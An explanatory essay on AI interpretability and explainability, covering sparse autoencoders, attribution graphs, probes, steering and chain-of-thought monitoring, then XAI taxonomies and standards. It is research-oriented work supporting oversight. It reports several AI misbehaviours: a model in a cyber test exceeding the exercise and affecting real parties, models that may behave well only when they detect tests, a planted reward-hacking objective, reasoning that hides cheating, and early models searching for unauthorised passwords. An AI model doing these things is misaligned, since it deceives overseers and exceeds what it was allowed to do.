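AI safety researchers worry about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. An engineer who suspects that an image classifier relies on a copyright tag can move the tag and see whether the output changes, because the classifier behaves the same way in an experiment as in ordinary use. A capable language model, however, may recognise a test, so good behaviour during the test could mean that it behaves well in general or only when it detects signs of a test.

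This problem underlies a disagreement from October 2026 between Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause could be better training, or the newer models may know when they are in a test. More tests of the same kind probably won't settle this, because a model that recognises tests would pass those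 too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the general case for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers choose a network's basic design, its data and its training algorithm, but they don't design the mechanisms that training produces. Amodei thinks training could therefore give a model the ability to deceive people, or an inclination to seek power, without anyone intending it. He argues that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether this has happened, because a deceptive model would try to look honest.

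Opacity also makes it hard to show that the danger is real. Amodei wrote that nobody yet had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world use, so people had to rely on theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable. He wanted something like a brain scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie. He expected this to take five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

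Amodei explains well why a model's behaviour may not be enough evidence. Whether its internals are better evidence depends on how well people can read them. A heat map that marks the important words in a question doesn't show what the network did with those words, so researchers have built other tools to try to reverse-engineer the network's computations. Their field is called mechanistic interpretability.

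### Neurons with several meanings

An obvious way to start is to look at single neurons (hidden units). Between about 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in image networks that responded to recognisable things such as wheels or cars. They could sometimes also see how these neurons worked together. For example, Amodei describes a car detector that responded when wheel detectors were active in the lower part of the car.

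Interpreting individual neurons worked much less well for language models. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Most neurons in language models respond to similar mixtures, so knowing that one is active reveals little.

The main explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and has to record three concepts:

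| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 1 | 0 |
| Ships | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pianos | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three rows are directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by that neuron's number in the concept's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. For a text about horses, the total is 1 for horses and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so the layer detects only horses.

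If the text is about horses and ships, the two rows add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts register at half strength. If it is about all three concepts, the rows cancel out and nothing registers. Superposition is therefore useful only if the concepts rarely appear together, which is true of most concepts, such as Korean grammar and tax law.

### Sparse autoencoders

To undo superposition, researchers need to find the directions without knowing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that they train for this purpose on a large number of recorded activations. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

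f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once.

The example above shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the two neurons have activations of 2 and 0, and the autoencoder has already learned the three directions. It could reconstruct the activations exactly with the horse feature alone at a strength of 2, or with horses at 3, ships at 1 and pianos at 1, because the extra 1 of each cancels out. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the explanation with one concept.

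The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder's feature values too low, because a horse feature of 1.95 is penalized slightly less than one of 2. Some newer designs avoid this by fixing the number of features that can be active at once.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and often have another language model do this. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be only a few percent of them. Biologists have used the same tool on models of DNA and proteins.

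### Tracing an answer

A list of active features doesn't show how the network got from a question to an answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which connect the features with arrows. They made one for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Roughly, the method works like this:

1. Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate what the layers of the network do, using sparse features in place of neurons.
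2. They run the question through the network and record which features are active. They also record the remaining error, so that the graph shows how much it leaves unexplained.
3. They freeze the parts of the network that decide which words to combine. With those fixed, each feature adds a definite amount to later features, equal to its own activity times the weights on the path between them.
4. They delete the weak arrows and group similar features.

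Suppose a Texas feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 on the answer "Austin", a capital feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.4, and a Dallas feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.1. Multiplying activity by weight gives contributions of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4, so more than half of the support for "Austin" comes through the Texas feature. In the real graph, the Dallas feature activated the Texas feature, which together with the capital feature led to "Austin". The model computed Texas as an intermediate step, although neither the question nor the answer mentioned it.

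An attribution graph explains only one answer, and it describes a replacement for the network, not the network itself. Rudin's objection that a surrogate can match a model's outputs but misrepresent its reasons therefore applies here too. The method also freezes the choice of which words to combine, so it can't explain that choice. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried.

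### Probes and steering

If researchers already know what they are looking for, they can use a linear probe. They collect examples with and without some property, such as harmful intent, record the network's activations for each one, and fit a logistic regression that uses the activations to estimate how likely the property is to be present. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every conversation, but it needs labelled examples. It also shows only that the activations contain the information, and the network may not use it.

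Steering can test that. Researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the network is running, or subtract it, and see whether the output changes:

x → x + αv

In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Lindsey and colleagues also altered features to check their graph. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step.

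If α is too large, steering can push the network into a state that never occurs naturally, and strange outputs are then weak evidence of how it normally works. Researchers can check for this by steering equally hard in a random direction and comparing the results.

### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a language model. They had trained the model to do whatever would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that rate its answers during training. The training included invented documents about these programs' supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit the biases, including some that the researchers hadn't trained it to exploit, and its answers didn't readily reveal the objective when people asked about it.

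Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it.

This doesn't prove that interpretability made the difference, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Sparse autoencoders helped some of the successful teams, but Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. That search worked partly because the researchers had planted the objective by writing documents about it. If a model developed a bad objective by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

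In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. That is a useful minimum standard, but overt sabotage is the easiest kind to catch.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 it tested whether they were better than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a small Google model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test included harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to put an alarming text into capital letters.

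They expected the autoencoder to have an advantage, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and so should work better on new kinds of request. But an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new requests. A detector based on a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

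This was apparently because the autoencoder lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe also did worse on the new requests.

Smith and colleagues did find one use for the features, which was to reveal accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods.

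The DeepMind team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. It turned to other work, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. At the end of 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda, set out the more pragmatic aim of choosing problems that matter for safety and using whatever method solved them, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

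Marks disagreed with part of this. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, he argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task, because a probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly what it has to find. He thinks interpretability is most valuable where nobody can collect such examples. For instance, when people approve of a model's answers, those answers may reflect what it has computed to be correct or what it predicts people will believe. If people are usually right, the two produce the same answers, and it is hard to label examples that separate them. Another participant doubted that this would happen much in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

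Marks's point is fair for this task, but Nanda replied that the task was only one of several reasons for the change. Other attempts to use sparse autoencoders had failed, and the features had many defects. One common defect is that a general feature stops responding to some cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. Nanda thought that if the tool were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for it.

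Later evidence supports the doubts about the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data with known true features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but found only 7–9% of the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right, as the horse example with three features also suggests.

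In the 2026 paper *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the results by arguing that sparse autoencoders may be worse than other tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. That fits most of the evidence, including the stray brackets. It also means that researchers still have to check an autoencoder's findings by other means, and that finding nothing suspicious doesn't show a model is safe.

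### Reading what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easy to read and search without any of the tools above. It can also be part of the computation, because the model uses what it has already written to produce the next words. A model that can't solve a long problem in one step has to write down some of the intermediate results.

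In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model as a monitor to read the reasoning of a model that was learning to program. This monitor detected more cheating than one that could see only the programming model's actions, because the reasoning often included plans to cheat.

But a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When A was wrong, they gave plausible arguments for it.

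Newer models trained to reason at length did better but still performed poorly. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Attribution graphs show more directly how a model's explanation can differ from its computation. Lindsey and colleagues used them to trace how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. Asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the digits and carried the one. It had presumably learned that description from human text, and learned its actual method separately during training.

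Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. A model can use a hint or add two small numbers without writing anything down, but Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. Planning to sabotage a large project would probably be such a task. It therefore matters how much a model can work out silently, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, assesses "opaque reasoning" as a separate capability.

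Training can also make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing about cheating, it went on cheating but wrote about it less. Developers therefore have a reason not to grade the reasoning. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

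### What laboratories check before release

Anthropic has published a good deal about how it uses interpretability before releasing a model. An early case was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so researchers found directions in its activations that represented being tested and steered against them. Bad behaviour became somewhat more common, which suggests that these representations had accounted for part of the model's good results. A similar experiment could help with the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, but only if researchers found the right directions.

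Researchers also looked inside early versions of Claude Mythos Preview that had done things such as searching for passwords they weren't supposed to have. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. Looking at the features was useful because the written reasoning didn't always make clear what was going on. But researchers name features based on the texts that activate them, and a feature named for concealment might also be active when the model merely registers that an action would look suspicious. Researchers would need to use steering to show that the feature had influenced the action.

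In these cases, researchers already had some reason to suspect a problem and used the tools to investigate. It is harder to use interpretability to show that a model has no serious problem. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, describes its interpretability work as exploratory and includes it as one of several kinds of evidence, alongside checks on whether the model's written reasoning is faithful and exercises with deliberately misaligned models.

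The broader case about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims, none about what researchers have read inside the models. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight easily. Much of the rest depends on this, because finding no evidence of misalignment is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

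METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Interpretability therefore had little to do with METR's conclusion, which will become harder to defend as models become more capable.

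METR's pre-release evaluations of individual models don't fill this gap, because they have mostly been about whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning. METR (2026) notes that its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't try to assess the model's alignment. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's written report, so they couldn't run a probe or steer the models.

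## Can one taxonomy hold all these demands and tools?

Explainable AI now has so many taxonomies that researchers write surveys of the surveys. *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) merges the categories from more than 50 surveys into one scheme. A bank or a hospital would benefit most from a taxonomy that matched its question to a tool that answers it. Most taxonomies instead sort tools by how they work. Others sort them by the kind of understanding they give, how researchers test them, or who needs them. SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, fits into all of these schemes, and each shows a different aspect of it.

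### Where does SHAP belong?

Technical taxonomies usually classify a tool by whether it explains a finished model or is part of a readable one, whether it covers one output (local) or the whole model (global), whether it works on any model, and what form its output takes. SHAP explains a finished model and gives a number for each input. It usually explains one output, but people also average its values over many cases to rank the inputs for the whole model. Graziani and colleagues list it as local in one table and global in another. Kernel SHAP works on any model, while Tree SHAP works only on models made of decision trees.

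An engineer can use these labels to check whether a tool will run on her model. The labels don't specify whether the tool ranks inputs by absolute size or which comparison group it uses, and the comparison group can change the main reason given for refusing a loan. Two SHAP tools with identical labels can therefore give an applicant different reasons.

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else we can learn from it. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to the algorithm that trained it, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still sorted readable models by these levels in 2026. The post-hoc label is a useful warning about SHAP, because nobody can work through a network's calculations from a list of SHAP values. But the same category includes a program that writes refusal letters in the style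 of loan officers, even though the reasons it gives may have nothing to do with the model. Lipton admits that the division isn't absolute, and for a scorecard it almost disappears, because the SHAP values are the applicant's points minus an average.

Lipton also lists what people hope to get from interpretability: trust, knowledge of causes, models that still work in new conditions, useful information, and fair decisions. A tool can provide one of these without the others. For example, SHAP could correctly identify a borrower's debt ratio as a reason for a refusal. But borrowers can improve that ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without spending more, and SHAP's output wouldn't show the bank that the ratio will become a less reliable predictor once many of them do this.

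Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify the evidence for a tool:

- **Application-grounded** tests have people do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. An important baseline is how much explanations written by humans help.
- **Human-grounded** tests use a simpler task. People might have to predict a model's output from an explanation, or say which change to the inputs would alter it.
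- **Functionally-grounded** tests involve no people. A formal measure, such as the number of rules in a list, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

The FinRegLab study of credit models tested SHAP in the last of these ways. No applicant read a notice, so SHAP's good results don't show that its lists help anyone correct an error. Application-grounded tests are expensive, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that researchers who study language models rarely run them. The cheaper tests are good substitutes only if they predict the results of the expensive ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open whether they do, and the later comparison by Buçinca and colleagues suggests that human-grounded tests can be poor substitutes.

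Markus Langer and colleagues started with the people instead. In 2021 they defined stakeholders as those who operate AI systems, try to improve them, are affected by their decisions, deploy them or regulate them, a definition quoted in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the construction industry. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) describes the same work as having only four groups, without the regulators. Langer and colleagues also distinguish between, for example, whether a system is fair and whether a person can find out if it is.

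Under this scheme, a list of SHAP values for one refusal suits the applicant. A regulator would rather see patterns across thousands of refusals, and a developer might prefer a tool that uses the model's internals. But someone's role doesn't fully determine what they need to know, because a refused applicant needs different information for recourse than for contesting the decision.

### Why do the taxonomies disagree?

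Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Some sort tools by how they extract information from a model, others by the kind of result, and others along several independent dimensions. A fourth group mixes these approaches. The same tool often gets different labels:

| Tool | Labels in different taxonomies |
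|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature-oriented; feature relevance; feature importance (perturbation-based) |
| LIME | Surrogate model; explanation by simplification; feature importance (perturbation-based) |
| Integrated gradients | Feature relevance; feature importance (gradient-based); local perturbations |
| Counterfactual explanations | Local explanation; example-based explanation |

The labels for SHAP are mostly different names for the same idea. LIME's labels reflect a real overlap, since LIME fits a surrogate and then reads feature scores from it. Mixed taxonomies handle such cases badly because they treat "local", "visual", "simplification" and "feature relevance" as mutually exclusive, while Speith points out that LIME could plausibly be all four.

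Researchers disagree even about the field's basic terms, "interpretable" and "explainable". *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers think that a model people can interpret is therefore self-explanatory. Others think that all explainable models are interpretable but not all interpretable models are explainable, and many use the two words interchangeably.

Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that records a tool's stage, scope, way of working, result and output format separately, and allows several labels under each. The second is a searchable database of tools classified this way. The third is a decision tree in which people answer questions about their situation to find a suitable type of tool, with separate trees for different fields.

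The combined taxonomy would remove many of the contradictions, but it would also lose some useful distinctions because Speith puts counterfactual explanations under feature relevance. The applicant can learn from a relevance score how much her income counted, but she needs a counterfactual to learn how much income would have been enough. Speith suggests adding finer subcategories, but one taxonomy that Speith reviewed already has more than 30 dimensions, which is too many to give an overview.

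Speith also considers adding fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches the model. Fidelity would matter more to a borrower than most of the other labels, but one rating per tool wouldn't be enough. In the FinRegLab study, whether SHAP or LIME did better depended partly on the model. A database would need a fidelity entry for each combination of tool and model, and perhaps for each comparison group.

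The decision tree is the most promising of the three for people outside computer science, because it starts from what they need. Schwalbe and Finzel deliberately left the analysis of users and their goals out of their much larger taxonomy, and concentrated on the traits of the tools. But a decision tree is useful only if good evidence supports its recommendations.

Zhong would describe each explanation as a series of steps. Some tools use SHAP values to choose which inputs a counterfactual should change, so they have two labels. Zhong's framework records where the SHAP values came from, how they were used to search for a counterfactual, and what the applicant was told. This record would help an auditor trace a claim to its evidence but, as Zhong acknowledges, it doesn't establish that the claim is faithful or that the applicant understood it.

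### Eight fields and one definition

Most taxonomies come from computer scientists. Graziani and colleagues wanted one that lawyers and sociologists could use too, so they held a public online round table on 29 April 2021, with 18 invited experts, seven short talks and a panel discussion. The resulting taxonomy covers law, ethics, cognitive psychology, machine learning, symbolic AI, sociology, labour rights and healthcare research.

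The experts use the same words for different things. For sociologists, interpretability has to create trust between people and machines. Specialists in labour rights want transparency so that workers can find out whether an algorithm discriminates against them. Psychologists distinguish transparency, an unbiased account of a system's workings, from explanation, in which people select a few causes to suit the listener. The ethicists worry that any interpretation loses some meaning, either by leaving out important details or by including more than the listener can follow.

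Engineers and EU lawyers differ most clearly over what "transparent" means. Engineers treat transparency as a property of the model itself, whoever is looking at it, while in EU law it depends on what the recipient can understand. An engineer would call the bank's scorecard transparent even if the applicant can't read formulas, but handing it to that applicant wouldn't satisfy the Court of Justice. A counterfactual might help to satisfy the Court, though an engineer would learn nothing from it about the model's parts.

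Graziani and colleagues also describe a legal scale by Adrien Bibal and colleagues, who found that laws on private decisions may require any of four things: the main features behind a decision, all the features, the way they combine, or an understandable representation of the whole model. SHAP can provide the first two, but it does not show well how features combine because it splits their joint effect between them.

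Graziani and colleagues based their own definition of interpretability on mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another theory so that every theorem remains valid. They define it as the ability to give something meaning through "a translation that does not change its original validity". Under this definition, an AI system is interpretable if someone can translate its working principles and outcomes into language that people understand, without affecting the system's validity.

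Read strictly, this definition excludes approximate surrogates. In the earlier example, the scorecard approves an applicant whom the bank's two-unit network refuses, so it does not preserve the network's validity. Graziani and colleagues therefore relax the definition to admit approximations that preserve validity as far as possible. The relaxed definition includes LIME and many other common tools, but it sets no minimum, so a surrogate that disagrees with the network on a third of applicants could qualify if nobody had found a better one.

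They then match families of tools to seven goals. These are some of the results:

| Family | Interpretability | Explainability | Transparency | Accountability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global surrogates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influential training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature importance (SHAP) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
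| Local surrogates (LIME) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saliency maps | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual explanations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The table's interpretability column contradicts the paper's text, which recommends local tools for that goal because they let users interpret a system's outcomes. The table lists no local family as providing interpretability, but it does list global surrogates, even though the text warns that global tools can be rather inaccurate about single cases. One could defend the table by arguing that interpretability requires explaining the whole system, but then the text's recommendation would be wrong.

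Other entries are doubtful too. Counterfactuals are listed as providing transparency, although they needn't reveal any of a model's parts. All readable models are listed as providing robustness, but according to the text, understanding a model isn't enough to achieve it. The readable rules about asthma and pneumonia, for example, were not robust.

Accountability is the hardest goal to match to a tool. The model in the Dutch fraud case may well have been readable, but the people it flagged could not hold anyone to account because of secrecy. Accountability also depends on what an institution discloses and whether anyone can appeal, which a table of tools and goals does not cover.

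Graziani and colleagues say they don't want to impose one taxonomy above others. Their collection of meanings from different fields is useful even if the table isn't. For example, a lawyer and an engineer could avoid an expensive misunderstanding by comparing their definitions of "transparent" before they write a contract.

### Is interpretability only a means to other ends?

People affected by a decision often want it not to have happened, rather than to have it explained, as Graziani and colleagues note, citing the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale. In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan objected more generally that interpretability is usually a means to other ends, which people can often achieve directly. For example, an auditor can test whether a model treats women worse than men by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in sex and comparing the results, without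 knowing how the model works.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had already conceded part of this, noting that researchers on fairness and privacy had formally defined their goals and made progress without interpretability. They also thought explanations unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences or where long experience has shown that a system works, and gave postal sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. The credit research also supports Krishnan, since automated searches for fairer models worked better than using explanations to find inputs to remove.

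People can test directly only for problems they have thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the remaining gap incompleteness, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. If a hospital's definition of a good model leaves something out, no calculation will reveal the omission. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma problem by reading the rules, although they could easily have tested for it once they knew about it.

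Some people also want understanding for its own sake. A mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true won't be satisfied with an assurance that it is. American law entitles a rejected loan applicant to the lender's actual reasons, even if the rejection was fair and accurate. Krishnan's objection is therefore strongest where people can define and measure what they want, and it will apply to more cases as they learn to measure more.

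In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose moving most of the effort from explanation to verification. Experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify it. Their argument, which uses acetaminophen (paracetamol) as its example, is much like the one Alex John London made about aspirin. They object to post-hoc explanations meant to win end users' trust. They argue that a faithful explanation of a complex model is too complicated for its users, while a simple one is incomplete or false. They still want technical research on models' internals.

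There is plenty of evidence for their doubts, including Jabbour's trial of heat maps. But part of their conclusion follows from how they define explainable AI. If a second model matched the original completely, they would call the original interpretable and say it needed no explaining, so a fully successful explanation would no longer count as explainable AI. Counterfactuals are an exception to the dilemma, as they are to Rudin's similar argument, because they can be both simple and faithful.

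Verification also has gaps. A hospital can eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Even if certification showed that the bank's model works well on average, the applicant still couldn't tell that the bank had mixed up her file with someone else's.

### Can anyone write the demand down?

Companies that must build explainable systems, and auditors who must check them, need more than a taxonomy, and standards bodies have begun to help. In 2025 ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability that relates methods to the objectives of different stakeholders over a system's life cycle. The engineering association IEEE has had a transparency standard since 2021. Schwalbe and Finzel mention a draft ISO document on road vehicles that explicitly requires machine-learning components to be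 explainable.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, say that there is still no definition that works for every kind of system. They compared four earlier ones and combined them as follows:

An explanation is information I that helps a representative R of a target group G understand X in a context C and with a goal θ.

For the refused applicant, *X* is the refusal, *G* is applicants, and *C* might be a letter that arrives after the decision. If *θ* is getting a loan next year, *I* could be the income she would need. If *θ* is contesting the decision, *I* should include the missed payments on her file, so that she can check them. The definition allows for the same applicant needing different information for different goals, which a list of stakeholders misses.

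Leue and colleagues go further and require the information to be provably correct and measurably helpful. These are good requirements for a system, but they make the definition awkward. It is useful to be able to say that a lender who gives a false reason has given a false explanation, whereas under this definition the lender has given no explanation at all. The same text could also be an explanation for a reader it helps and not for one it doesn't.

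In practice, developers often write much vaguer demands. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 practitioners about what makes a good explainability requirement and turned the answers into a guideline with ten properties, such as being unambiguous and verifiable. They also built a tool that uses a language model to help people follow it. One of the tool's worst results was a requirement that a mathematics app provide explanations to make its interface easier to understand. It didn't specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear, or how to tell whether they had worked.

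The practitioners also rated correctness highly, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out of the guideline because nobody can tell from the text of a requirement whether it matches what people need. Asking people doesn't fully solve this, because of what Obaidi and colleagues describe as a "why-not mentality", in which users say yes when offered an explanation because the drawbacks don't occur to them. This mentality may have raised the score for explanations in the 1981 survey of physicians.

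A system may also have to meet several requirements at once. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) proposed layers of explanation, so that different groups could use the ones they needed. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping one record of a model's behaviour that everyone can query. Its core is a readable surrogate that must agree with the model on every case observed. When a new case contradicts the surrogate, an algorithm has to revise it. If the bank's record contained only applicants with up to three missed payments, the scorecard would meet this requirement. The first applicant with 76,000 euros and four missed payments would force a revision.

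This would stop a bank from giving its customers and its auditor incompatible explanations of the same model. But agreement on past cases doesn't guarantee agreement on the next one, and Müller and colleagues don't claim that the surrogate reveals the model's real reasoning. An AI safety researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only during tests would learn little from a record of those tests.

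### Matching demands to tools

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested deriving the categories from results. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each tool, and a measure in each cell of how well the tool helped people do the task. Statistical analysis might then show which tasks are alike. They guessed that a doctor at a bedside and a moderator checking social media posts might need similar explanations, since both must judge a single case quickly, while a scientist with days to study a large dataset would need something else.

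Nobody can fill in such a table yet, because every cell needs an experiment with people doing the real task. Until then, one taxonomy can describe the tools reasonably well if it allows several labels for each, but it can't say which tool will meet a demand. That also depends on the model, on the exact question, and on what the person can do with the answer. It is more practical to start with the question and decide in advance what would count as success:

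| Who asks | Question | Tools | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused borrower | Which of my details led to this? | Scorecard; SHAP with a suitable comparison group | The notice names the factors that really lowered her score, and she can check them |
| Borrower who will reapply | What would have to change? | Counterfactual explanation | She makes the change, gets the loan and repays it |
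| Person contesting a decision | Is this decision wrong? | Access to the data; queries with corrected values | She can find an error and get the decision reversed |
| Platform workers' representative | How does the system treat all of us? | List of the main parameters and their weights | Workers can spot and challenge an unfair pattern |
| Bank supervisor | Will the model still work when conditions change? | Readable model; independent validation | The validator finds weaknesses before they cause losses |
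| Defendant or court | Can the defence test this evidence? | Rule list or scorecard that is open to inspection | A lawyer can reproduce the score and challenge a rule |
| Engineer | Is the model right for the wrong reason? | Heat maps; influence functions; changing the inputs | Correcting the fault improves results on new kinds of data |
| Hospital choosing a model | Has it learned something dangerous? | GA²M curves; tests in other hospitals | Experts find the problem before it harms a patient |
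| Doctor or intelligence analyst | Should I accept this output? | Evidence that is quick to check, such as outlined cells or a video clip | She accepts more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones |
| Drone operator | When will it fail? | Test flights; after-action reviews | She can predict failures on new missions |
| Scientist | What has the model discovered? | Attribution; concept discovery | A proof or an experiment confirms the pattern |
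| AI safety researcher | Is the model hiding an aim? | Probes; sparse autoencoders; steering; reading its written reasoning | The tools reveal hidden aims that tests of behaviour miss |
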